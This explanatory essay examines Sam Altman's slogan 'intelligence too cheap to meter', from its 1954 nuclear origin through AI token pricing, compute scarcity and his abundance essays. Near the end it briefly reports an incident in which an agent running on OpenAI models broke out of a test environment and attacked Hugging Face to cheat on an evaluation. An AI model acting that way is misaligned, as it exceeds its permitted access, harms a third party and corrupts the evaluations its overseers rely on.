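# Sam Altman's "intelligence too cheap to meter" and his essays on AI and abundance

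## Where the phrase comes from and what Altman means by it

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has used the slogan "intelligence too cheap to meter" since 2024 to describe the future he wants, in which artificial intelligence (AI) costs so little that people use it without thinking about the bill. The phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear programme. He told a dinner of science writers in September 1954 that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Homes that run on nuclear power still have meters more than seventy years later, and Altman has acknowledged that this makes it an odd phrase to borrow.

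### Strauss's forecast

The dinner marked the twentieth anniversary of the National Association of Science Writers, and TodayInSci's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss* dates it to 16 September. In the same passage of the speech, Strauss forecast fast and safe travel under the seas, far longer human lives, and an end to great famines. He said that a serious government body ought not to make predictions and that these were his own, a distinction few people have kept since.

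Strauss almost certainly meant power from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that reactors use. In 1980 a nuclear industry trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, argued that he had meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, and couldn't name it because the Commission's fusion programme was still secret in 1954. Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), checked this claim against Strauss's papers for the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found nothing to support it. The staff's suggestions for the speech dealt with reactors and isotopes. Days after the dinner, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". When he could discuss fusion publicly, in August 1955, he called it a very distant prospect.

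Utilities saw the flaw in the forecast early. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were free, customers would still have to pay for the reactor, the power lines and the people who run them. Charging per kilowatt-hour recovers those costs and gives customers a reason to use less electricity. The trade magazine *Electrical World* said utilities would gladly take many more customers, "with a meter in each and every one". Months before the dinner, the Commission itself had told Congress only that reactors might eventually cost about as much as conventional plants.

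### What it takes to drop a meter

Strictly speaking, something is too cheap to meter when measuring each customer's use costs more than it saves, so the supplier is better off charging a flat fee or giving it away.

Suppose one more unit costs *c* to supply, and a customer uses *q* more units when extra units are free than when each one has a price. A meter then saves the supplier *c* × *q* per customer. If the meter costs *m* to run, including the device, billing and complaints, the supplier should drop it once *c* × *q* falls below *m*. Metering can still be worthwhile at a very low price, because *q* may be large. Electricity costs cents per kilowatt-hour, and utilities still meter it.

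Phone calls pass the test because a call adds almost nothing to the cost of a network that already exists, and a person can only talk for so many hours a day. When Altman's slogan came up in a 2024 thread under Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, one reader wrote that nothing ever becomes too cheap to meter and gave phone service as an example. Others replied that their calls had been unmetered for years. Home broadband is similar. The network is expensive, but an extra gigabyte adds little to the cost, and many households pay a flat monthly fee.

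Strauss told the radio reporters that power would become too cheap to meter, as water already was. New York City did charge many buildings for water by their size and number of fixtures at the time. The comparison is awkward, though, because the city moved towards meters in the 1980s to get people to use less water.

A chatbot subscription with usage limits only looks unmetered. The customer pays the same fee every month, but the company counts the requests and slows or stops the service when the allowance runs out. AI without such limits can be very costly to supply because of *q*, as OpenAI found within days of launching Sora, its app for AI-made video, in the autumn of 2025. Altman (2025) wrote in *Sora update #1* that people were making far more videos than the company had expected, many of them for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation".

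### Altman's uses of the phrase

OpenAI usually counts tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, each about three quarters of an English word. Producing tokens takes compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. Some of that compute goes into training, in which a model learns from data for weeks or months, and some into inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. In a March 2026 talk, transcribed by Rev as *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman compared training to the first 22 years of a person's life and inference to the second an adult needs to solve a physics problem. A company pays for training once per model, however many people use it, much as a utility pays for a reactor. Inference can be metered because each request adds to its cost.

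Altman used the slogan on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, while explaining that OpenAI could not yet give free users a model as good as GPT-4 because it was "very expensive". According to Slashdot's summary, he did not know when intelligence too cheap to meter would arrive, but believed it could for "a pretty high level of intelligence". The promise therefore covers good AI but not the best. The same month, Stark's *Too cheap to meter?* (2024) repeated a similar line from Altman without giving a source, and described the comments it drew on LinkedIn. Those comments already included nearly all the objections of 2026. People argued about what "intelligence" means, called Altman a huckster and brought up stolen intellectual property.

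The phrase came back in July 2024 with a small, cheap model. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) lists the model's price as 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Although the price was very low, OpenAI was still metering use by charging per token.

By June 2025 Altman was bolder. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence too cheap to meter was "well within grasp", and that its cost should in time fall to near that of electricity, which is still metered. On 22 July 2025, he told a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital that OpenAI looked "about to deliver on" the slogan, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*. As evidence, he cited a more than tenfold fall each year in the cost of a "unit of intelligence",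 and a coding job that once took an expert days but that AI had finished in five minutes for under a dollar. Both claims are about price, and neither shows that AI use could go unmetered.

### "On a meter"

On 11 March 2026, at the investment firm BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington, Altman repeated the slogan and then, within a couple of minutes, seemed to contradict it. Explaining why OpenAI spends so much on data centres before it has the revenue to match, he said the company wants to make intelligence too cheap to meter, which he called "an old phrase from the energy industry that didn't quite work". When the interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, who sits on OpenAI's board, asked about the link between compute and revenue, Altman said every model provider's business would come to look like selling tokens. Intelligence would be "a utility like electricity or water", and people would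 "buy it from us on a meter", whereas Strauss had used water as his example of something nobody bothered to measure.

Altman went on to say that if OpenAI has too little compute, either it cannot sell what people want, or the price rises and AI "kind of goes to rich people", or society ends up rationing it by central planning. He proposed building enough compute to flood the market.

The reaction was mostly hostile. In *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, Gizmodo imagined someone unable to pay an intelligence bill and read the word "utility" as a tacit admission that AI will need government subsidy. That inference is weak, because customers' bills can fund a utility and Altman asked for no subsidy in the talk. But Gizmodo has some grounds for suspicion, because Altman and OpenAI's finance chief had earlier suggested government backing for the company's investments and then backed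 away from the idea. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, put the line about the rich near the top of *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026).

The clip circulated again on 25 May. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* acknowledged that the comparison makes business sense, since thousands of companies already use other companies' models and pay by use. It then listed people's objections: a handful of firms controlling access to advanced reasoning, a gap between those who can afford the best of it and those who can't, and a product built from the writing of millions who were never paid. These complaints are about who owns the supply, and a lower price addresses only the one about affordability.

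The newsletter Disconnect was harsher. It accused Altman of trying to enclose intelligence like common land, with chatbots dulling people's minds and companies then selling the intelligence back to them. It also said nobody would ever achieve metered intelligence in practice, which is strange because developers were already paying OpenAI by the token. Those fees cover work done on OpenAI's machines, and people can still think for themselves for free. The accusation would hold if people came to depend on those machines so heavily that they could not manage without them. Disconnect cites studies in which students who relied on chatbots retained less, which is a real worry for schools but far from a situation in which the public has to pay to think.

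Brock (2026) makes a more philosophical objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. This matters little to the business of selling tokens, since a token is a quantity of text whatever intelligence turns out to be. It is a bigger problem for Altman's "unit of intelligence", because no such unit exists and people can only price a fixed level of performance on a chosen task.

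Read charitably, the two BlackRock remarks are compatible. People in rich countries turn on a lamp without thinking about the cost, even though their electricity is metered, and Altman told BlackRock that he wants intelligence to be something the next generation "doesn't think about". On that reading, "too cheap to meter" means too cheap to worry about, and the meter is there for heavy users. He also spoke of customers who may someday spend billions of dollars on a single problem, and no flat fee could sensibly cover both them and someone with a simple question.

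It's a reasonable position, but it isn't what the phrase means, and AI looks like a bad candidate for the literal version. A person can only make so many phone calls, but software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, can use tokens all night, so *q* has no obvious ceiling. Altman seems to think so too. 李 reports in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业* that Altman, in a Stanford interview, imagined each person running ten or even a hundred agents. He also expected compute to stay short, in some sense, for as long as AI keeps improving, in which case usage will still be metered.

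Customers may want their usage metered. Altman discussed token pricing on a podcast in October 2026, in a segment that Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, labelled "Token pricing is fake". Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, reports that OpenAI had planned to drop token billing with its next model and quote a single price per task, which would still have been a form of metering, with a larger unit. Customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even where padded output made that more expensive, because they did not trust a price they could not break down. In the same interview, Altman put the compute for one mathematical proof at about $10 million, which gives some idea of the costs a flat fee would have to cover.

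### The four essays

The slogan is shorthand for an argument that Altman has made at more length in four essays on his own websites.

"Moore's Law for Everything" (March 2021) is the longest, at well over 2,000 words, and came out more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, Altman argues that AI will do more and more of the work people are now paid to do, which will make goods cheap and shift wealth to the owners of companies and land. He proposes that the state tax those owners and give every adult citizen a share through an American Equity Fund.

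Altman published "The Intelligence Age", an essay of roughly a thousand words, in September 2024, the month OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason step by step before answering. He argues that AI keeps improving as developers add resources, and will bring wide prosperity if the world builds enough infrastructure. He writes that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable humans across most intellectual work, could arrive in "a few thousand days", a phrase highlighted by Morris (2024) in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*. He also warns, as he did at BlackRock, that without enough infrastructure AI becomes "mostly a tool for rich people". MSPoweruser's *Sam Altman wants to make AI cheaper* quotes this passage.

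*Three Observations* (9 February 2025) came out the day before an international AI summit in Paris. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Altman admits is loose and uses to mean a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He argues that spending on AI should keep growing because more resources reliably produce more intelligence, the price of a given level of intelligence falls about tenfold every year, and each further gain in intelligence is worth far more than the last. Near the end, he worries that AI could upset the balance between capital and labour, and suggests that relentlessly driving down the cost of intelligence might do much to share the gains.

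"The Gentle Singularity" (10 June 2025) is a progress report and forecast for the coming decade, about 1,600 words long. Altman says that the takeoff towards superintelligence has already begun, that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with both (and good governance) people could in theory have anything else.

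## How fast the price of intelligence is falling, and how far it can fall

Altman's main evidence for cheap intelligence is a rule from *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Independent measurements broadly support the rule, and some show faster falls. But his example of it is wrong as written, and customers' bills have risen even as the price of a fixed level of AI has fallen.

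### The three observations

Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly compute and data. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If that factor is ten and a model reaches some level for $10 million, the next step up takes $100 million, the one after that $1 billion, and the one after that $10 billion. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds the same amount of intelligence as going from $10 million to $100 million.

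Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves that show how a model's error in predicting text shrinks as compute grows. When it launched GPT-4, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final error on a body of code by extrapolating from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast the pass rate on some coding problems, but said that other abilities were still hard to predict. Altman goes beyond these findings when he treats prediction error as a measure of intelligence, and a different measure could give a different curve for the same models.

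Anyone with a list of prices and test scores can check the claim that the price falls tenfold each year. If that claim and the logarithm rule both held exactly, the intelligence a customer could buy on a fixed budget would rise by the same amount every year.

Altman's remaining observation is that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". With exponential growth, each step multiplies value by the same number, as in $1, $10, $100, $1,000. With super-exponential growth, the multiplier itself grows, as in $1, $10, $1,000, $1,000,000. Each step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, so if it only multiplied value by five, costs would eventually overtake value. A multiplier that grows without limit eventually passes ten, and from then on value grows faster than spending. This is why Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment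 to stop soon.

The essay asserts this without giving any data, although the case for spending depends on it more than on anything else. Even if it is true, the value might go to society while the investors lose their money.

### The 150-fold example

To illustrate the tenfold rule, Altman wrote that the price per token fell "about 150x" between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's own list prices fell far less. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. OpenAI's *Announcing GPT-4o in the API!* lists GPT-4o at $5 and $15, and The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts GPT-4o prices and quadruples output tokens* reports a further cut in August 2024.

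| Model | Date | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Fall from GPT-4 (read / written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6-fold / 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold / 100-fold |
| GPT-4o, updated | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | 12-fold / 6-fold |

OpenAI also sold a version of GPT-4 for longer documents at twice the price. From that higher price to the price after the August cut, the fall is still only 24-fold for reading and 12-fold for writing.

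GPT-4o mini fits far better. The midpoint of its two ratios is 150, and for a customer who sends three tokens for every one the model writes, the price fell 143-fold. Altman probably meant this model and left out "mini". That makes the claim slightly different, because GPT-4o mini didn't match GPT-4 on every measure. OpenAI reported that it scored 82% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with about 86% for GPT-4, though it did better in rankings based on which chatbot's answers people preferred.

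The corrected example also doesn't fit the rule, because a 150-fold fall over the 16 months from March 2023 to July 2024 is about 43-fold a year (150^(12/16)), more than four times the rule's rate. The price of GPT-4o, with the same three-to-one mix of tokens, fell fivefold in 14 months, or about fourfold a year. Both rates are faster than Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer chips, which Altman states as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year.

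A better example, Gemini 2.0 Flash from OpenAI's competitor Google, had appeared four days before the essay. It beat GPT-4 on MMLU, scoring 88%, at a blended price of 18 cents per million tokens, compared with $37.50 for GPT-4. That is a 208-fold fall in just under 23 months, or about 17-fold a year.

### Independent measurements

Those blended prices come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In 2025 it chose many scores across six tests, found the cheapest model at each date that matched or beat each score, and fitted a trend to the prices. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

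The top of that range may be unreliable. The steepest falls all start after January 2024, and Epoch AI accepted trends with as few as four data points. Developers may also have trained cheap models on material from the tests, which would inflate their scores. Epoch AI left out reasoning models such as o1 because they use many more tokens per answer, so their price per token understates what each answer costs.

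Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with this problem by pricing the whole test. For models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. They found that the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They estimate a yearly fall of 5.3-fold for PhD-level science questions and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics. Their estimate for software engineering is 4.7-fold, but it covers so few models that the data are consistent with no fall at all. These results are better evidence for Altman's rule than his own example because they measure what a customer would pay to get the work done, at least on tests.

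They attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms and roughly 1.4-fold to better hardware, with competition between sellers explaining some of the rest. The rate also depends heavily on the level of performance. On the science questions, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, and that of the lowest band only 1.7-fold. So a tenfold yearly fall seems to describe abilities that were recently at the frontier. Epoch AI's figures show a similar slowdown in the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, which fell from $2 to 20 cents between March and December 2023, then only to 7 cents over the next ten months.

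Prices fall much more slowly for a customer who always buys from the same price tier. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Du counts both as faster than Moore's law, but the mid-priced rate is slightly slower than Altman's 18-month version of the law. Token prices understate what these customers gain, because the models they buy also get better each year.

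It is less clear whether the fall will last. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that sellers with spare capacity have been supplying tokens below cost to win customers. If so, prices could rise again. But Epoch AI considered whether shrinking profit margins explained the fall and found no clear evidence that they did, and spare capacity is hard to reconcile with the shortage OpenAI describes. The venture capital firm a16z expected costs to keep falling but thought the rate might slow, because some of the techniques behind the early gains may have little room left to improve.

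Altman's own figures have become more dramatic. In March 2026 he told BlackRock's summit that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper between o1 and GPT-5.4, according to Rev's transcript. He put the gap between the models at 16 months but said he might be wrong about the timing. The gap is 18 months if counted from o1's preview in September 2024, which implies that the cost fell 100-fold a year. That is possible, since the first reasoning models were probably inefficient, but nobody can check the figure because he didn't say which problem he meant or what method he used.

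The $10 million proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October, Altman bet that within a year of finishing it OpenAI could produce the same proof for a hundredth of the cost, Huxiu reports. Some of that saving would come easily, since by his account part of the $10 million went on learning how to organise teams of AI agents. He said later proofs had already been much cheaper on average.

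### Why bills rise while prices fall

"The price of intelligence" can mean at least four things. One is the price per token. Another is the price of a given level of AI, which Altman's rule describes. A business cares more about the cost of a finished task, including failed attempts, and its finance department cares about total spending. The first two can fall while the other two rise.

Suppose a company uses AI to fix software bugs. In the first year it pays $10 per million tokens, and each fix takes 20,000 tokens. A year later the same level of AI costs a tenth as much, but the company switches to a new model that reasons at length and checks its own work. The company also finds more bugs worth fixing.

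| | Year 1 | Year 2, same level of AI | Year 2, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | $5 |
| Tokens per task | 20,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.20 | $0.02 | $2 |
| Tasks per month | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Monthly spending | $200 | $100 | $10,000 |

The token price has halved and the price of last year's level of AI has fallen by 90%. The company's monthly bill is still 50 times higher, because it does five times as many tasks and chose a better model that costs ten times as much for each. With last year's level of AI, it could have done the same number of tasks for half its original bill.

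Real customers seem to behave like this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching any given score fell sharply. On the science questions, about half the apparent progress came with higher spending per test. At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on a set of abstract puzzles.

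In the October interview, Altman said the amount worth spending on a single problem is growing exponentially. A few years ago, he said, it was hard to usefully spend more than a dollar of compute on one problem, because GPT-4 couldn't turn 100,000 extra tokens into a better answer. Reasoning models could, and now a customer can set a team of agents on a problem, or run 10,000 such teams at once.

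Usage has grown as prices have fallen. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest user consumed about 100,000 tokens a month a little over six years ago, and that the figure has since risen a millionfold. That implies 100 billion tokens a month, which would cost $100,000 even at $1 per million. Some companies had begun ranking employees by how many tokens they used. Altman said in October that OpenAI has no such ranking and that a place near the top of one would count against a person's promotion. By June he was calling customers' token costs "a huge issue", according to Morales (2026) in *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*.

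*Three Observations* correctly adds that lower prices "lead to much more use", but if the price falls tenfold, total spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites Microsoft figures showing that tokens processed for customers of its Foundry platform grew about 30% a quarter, or 2.9-fold a year. That growth would be far too small to offset a tenfold price fall if everyone kept buying the same level of AI, but it easily offsets the roughly 1.6-fold yearly fall that Du finds for mid-priced models. Spending rises largely because customers keep moving to more capable models.

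They may not do so forever. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* cites the gene-sequencing company Illumina as a warning. Sequencing became far cheaper and investors expected demand to surge, but the blog forecasts that Illumina's revenue in 2026 will be about the same as in 2021.

### Electricity as a floor

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that as data centre construction becomes automated, the cost of intelligence should "eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second, but didn't explain how he got the number.

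If the figure is right, a million queries use 340 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $34 of power, or about three thousandths of a cent per query. Prices were well above this floor. At 2024 list prices, a million 500-token answers would cost $300 from GPT-4o mini and $5,000 from the updated GPT-4o, not counting the tokens in the questions. Power would account for about a tenth of the GPT-4o mini price and less than a hundredth of the GPT-4o price.

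The data centre itself accounts for most of the cost that the $34 leaves out. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* summarises an interview in which a host put the full cost of a data centre at about $50 billion per gigawatt of power capacity. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which at 10 cents each cost about $0.9 billion. Spread over five years, the $50 billion comes to $10 billion a year, so the building and its chips cost about eleven times as much as the power. A longer working life would narrow the gap, but chips age quickly. The $34 also leaves out training, staff and profit.

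Friar also endorsed an estimate of about $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt. If that is a yearly figure, OpenAI would lose more than 90% of this revenue by cutting its prices to the cost of power, and could never pay for the data center.

Altman's claim depends on automation, though. If robots mined the materials, made the chips and put up the buildings, labour would drop out of the cost, leaving mostly energy, raw materials, land and the profits of whoever owned the scarce parts. Electricity would then be a sensible guide to the long-run cost. OpenAI is designing its own chips and plans to use robots in construction, according to Huxiu, but building costs would have to fall more than tenfold before electricity became even half the total.

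The average query is also a poor guide to future usage. An agent that runs overnight might use as much energy as 10,000 ordinary queries, which costs 34 cents. A million such jobs would use $340,000 of power.

### "Abundant Intelligence" and the compute shortage

In September 2025, three months after "The Gentle Singularity", Altman published a short post about compute scarcity titled "Abundant Intelligence". He wrote that 10 gigawatts of compute might let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on Earth, and warned that without enough compute the world would have to choose between them. He proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a year of that output would cost $2.6 trillion.

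OpenAI started building on a huge scale. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from that autumn, lists Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle among its partners. But the shortage continued. Altman told BlackRock in March 2026 that OpenAI was always short of capacity and that he was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency per watt, to give construction time to catch up. Friar said there were "just not enough tokens available" and that there wouldn't be enough compute in 2026 either. In the Stanford interview that 李 reports, Altman said that if he were a student now, he would study how to make inference cheaper rather than how to build new models.

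The price of last year's level of AI can fall tenfold in a year even as customers compete for scarce compute to run this year's. As long as they do, the price of the best AI depends on what the highest bidder will pay and has little to do with the cost of electricity. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) presents a discussion with the analyst Dylan Patel about how those two companies could outbid everyone else for compute because they earn more from it.

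In October, Altman raised a related problem that cheaper tokens can't solve. If two companies compete at the same task and one can spend $10,000 on compute while the other can spend $100,000, he said, the result is obvious. A tenfold price cut would let both buy ten times as much, and the richer company would still win. He said how society should allocate compute is a big question, but didn't offer an answer.

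## Whether cheap intelligence would make everything else cheap

Most people would gain more from cheaper homes and medical care than from cheaper tokens. Altman argued in 2021 that AI would make nearly everything cheap, but US housing, health insurance and tuition have all become more expensive since. His argument is strongest for goods whose cost is mostly labour that machines can replace, and weak for land and for services in which people want to deal with a person.

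### The price argument

Altman (2021) writes in "Moore's Law for Everything" that people can afford a good life if they get more money or if prices fall. He prefers falling prices because they make everyone wealthier. Labour, he says, is "the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain". He expects the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero once AI is good enough to join the workforce, lowering the price of goods. He asks readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, a $1,000 item would cost about $31 in ten years and $1 in twenty.

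Altman gives the example of a house that robots build from materials mined on site, using solar power. The house would cost about as much as renting the robots, and robots made by other robots would be cheap to rent. But the house stands "on land you already own", so the example leaves out the cost of land, which is often the biggest expense of a house in an expensive city.

In his later essay "The Intelligence Age", which 腾讯新闻's *奥特曼发文谈智能时代* reprints in full, Altman says he expects AI to become good enough because "deep learning worked". Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, trains large networks of simple computing units to learn patterns from data. It has improved predictably as developers add compute and data. Altman expects everyone to have a team of virtual experts eventually, and every child a tutor in any subject. This depends on building enough chips and power plants. Otherwise,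 he warns, countries may fight wars over AI and mostly the rich will use it.

Cheap chatbots can't do physical work such as laying bricks, so the argument also needs robots. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman imagines people making the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, as well as the chip plants and data centres that AI needs.

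### Where the savings stop

Suppose a product costs $100, of which $60 is labour, $25 is materials and machines from suppliers, and $15 is land. AI takes over nine-tenths of the labour at almost no cost. Then the suppliers, whose costs are also 60% labour, automate the same share of their labour, and their prices fall by 54%. Finally, land doubles in price.

| | Today | AI does 90% of the labour | Suppliers automate too | Land doubles |
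|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $60 | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Materials and machines | $25 | $25 | $11.50 | $11.50 |
| Land | $15 | $15 | $15 | $30 |
| Total | $100 | $46 | $32.50 | $47.50 |

The first wave of automation cuts the $100 price by slightly more than half. Altman is right that savings further up the supply chain matter too, and they bring the price down to about a third of the original. But halving the price every two years would bring it to about $3 within a decade, and even free labour at every stage would leave $15 in land costs. Land's share of the cost rises from 15% to 63%.

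Altman predicts in *Three Observations* that many goods will eventually become far cheaper, but he accepts that luxuries and things in fixed supply, such as land, may rise in price by even more. In 2021, he was already assuming that US land would roughly double in value over ten years, partly because AI would make people notice how scarce it is.

That assumption is hard to reconcile with his promise about housing. A $400,000 home might consist of a $240,000 building on $160,000 of land. If the cost of the building halves every two years while the price of the land doubles over a decade, the building will cost $7,500 after ten years and the land $320,000. The home will then cost $327,500, a fall of 18%. If the whole price had halved on Altman's schedule, it would cost $12,500. Cheap construction could reduce the land each home needs by making tall buildings cheaper, but only where local rules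 allow them.

Human work can hold prices up in the same way. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet still needs four players, while factories need ever fewer workers to make the same goods. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), arguing that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve may limit growth, however quickly everything else improves.

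Jones and Tonetti estimate this effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using a model fitted to the history of US automation. They call the slow tasks "weak links". Automation speeds up growth in their model, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the speed-up, and 19% higher by 2060. These low figures depend on people remaining necessary for some tasks for a long time.

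Restrepo drops that assumption in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). If AI can do all economically valuable work given enough compute, the economy eventually automates every task that holds back growth. This outcome is much closer to Altman's vision, but wages then approach the cost of the compute that could do the same work, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. Goods may be cheap, but people who live on wages could still struggle to buy them. This is why Altman paired the price argument with a plan to share out wealth.

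OpenAI's own research gives reasons to expect weak links to last. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, notes that a job may survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because customers may want a human, institutions may need someone to hold accountable, or the work may require physical presence. Nursing and primary teaching arguably meet all three conditions.

### US prices since 2021

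Between March 2021, when Altman published the essay, and September 2025, US consumer prices rose by about 22% and the cost of shelter by about 27%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The health research group KFF put the average yearly premium for family insurance through an employer at $22,221 in 2021 and $26,993 in 2025, an increase of 21%. In-state tuition and fees at public four-year universities rose 13%, from $10,560 in 2020–21 to $11,950 in 2025–26, according to the College Board.

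Housing outpaced inflation, insurance premiums roughly kept up with it, and tuition became cheaper in real terms, probably for reasons that have little to do with AI. If these prices had all halved every two years, they would have fallen by 79% in four and a half years. The figures show that the process Altman described hadn't begun by 2025. They don't refute him, because he didn't say when the halving would start and AI has replaced little of the labour in these industries.

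Altman was less guarded about growth, writing that "once AI starts to arrive, growth will be extremely rapid". AI has clearly started to arrive, but *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in November 2026 that US hiring was stuck near 50,000 jobs a month and that JPMorgan saw growth slowing.

### The forecasts with dates

Altman's predictions about the technology itself have done much better.

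| Forecast | Made | Due | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2021 | March 2026 | Came true early |
| Systems that can figure out novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Came true |
| Thinking programs do assembly-line work | March 2021 | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Robots that can do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | 2027 ("may") | Not yet due |
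| Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | September 2024 | 1,000 days: June 2027; 3,000 days: December 2032 | Open |

Chatbots were reading contracts and answering medical questions well before 2026. The forecast about novel insights was riskier, but results in mathematics confirmed it. Besides OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Anthropic's AI, Claude, helped one of the company's mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

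Altman's robot forecast is loosely worded, since factory robots have welded cars for decades. He presumably means robots that can handle varied and unfamiliar jobs, which his argument about prices also requires.

"A few thousand days" is looser still. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, asked ChatGPT for a date and got December 2032, which assumes 3,000 days. Siegler called that the bare minimum and thought anything under 10,000 days would qualify, which moves the deadline to 2052. Altman also wrote that it "may take longer". He has since given a narrower date for a related milestone, predicting that data centres could hold more cognitive capacity than the world outside them by late 2028, about 1,500 days after the essay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). That milestone concerns the quantity of thinking, and reaching it wouldn't by itself show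 that AI thinks better than the best people.

In July 2026 Altman went further, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI overtakes people and progress becomes hard to predict. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses the remark alongside an incident the week before, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The analyst Brian Jackson was not convinced that the singularity had arrived, because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had given it and OpenAI could shut it down. Altman's gradual version of the singularity is very hard to disprove, since he expects each wonder to become routine and daily life to feel mostly normal.

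### Jobs, GDP and full automation

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman is fairly relaxed about work. He expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but thinks the world will grow rich quickly enough to consider policies it could never consider before. He also expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us. He thinks living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable", because in his view progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

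Altman sounded gloomier at BlackRock's summit in March 2026. He said that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people in many jobs can't outwork a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI. He added that nobody knew what to do about it and that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment".

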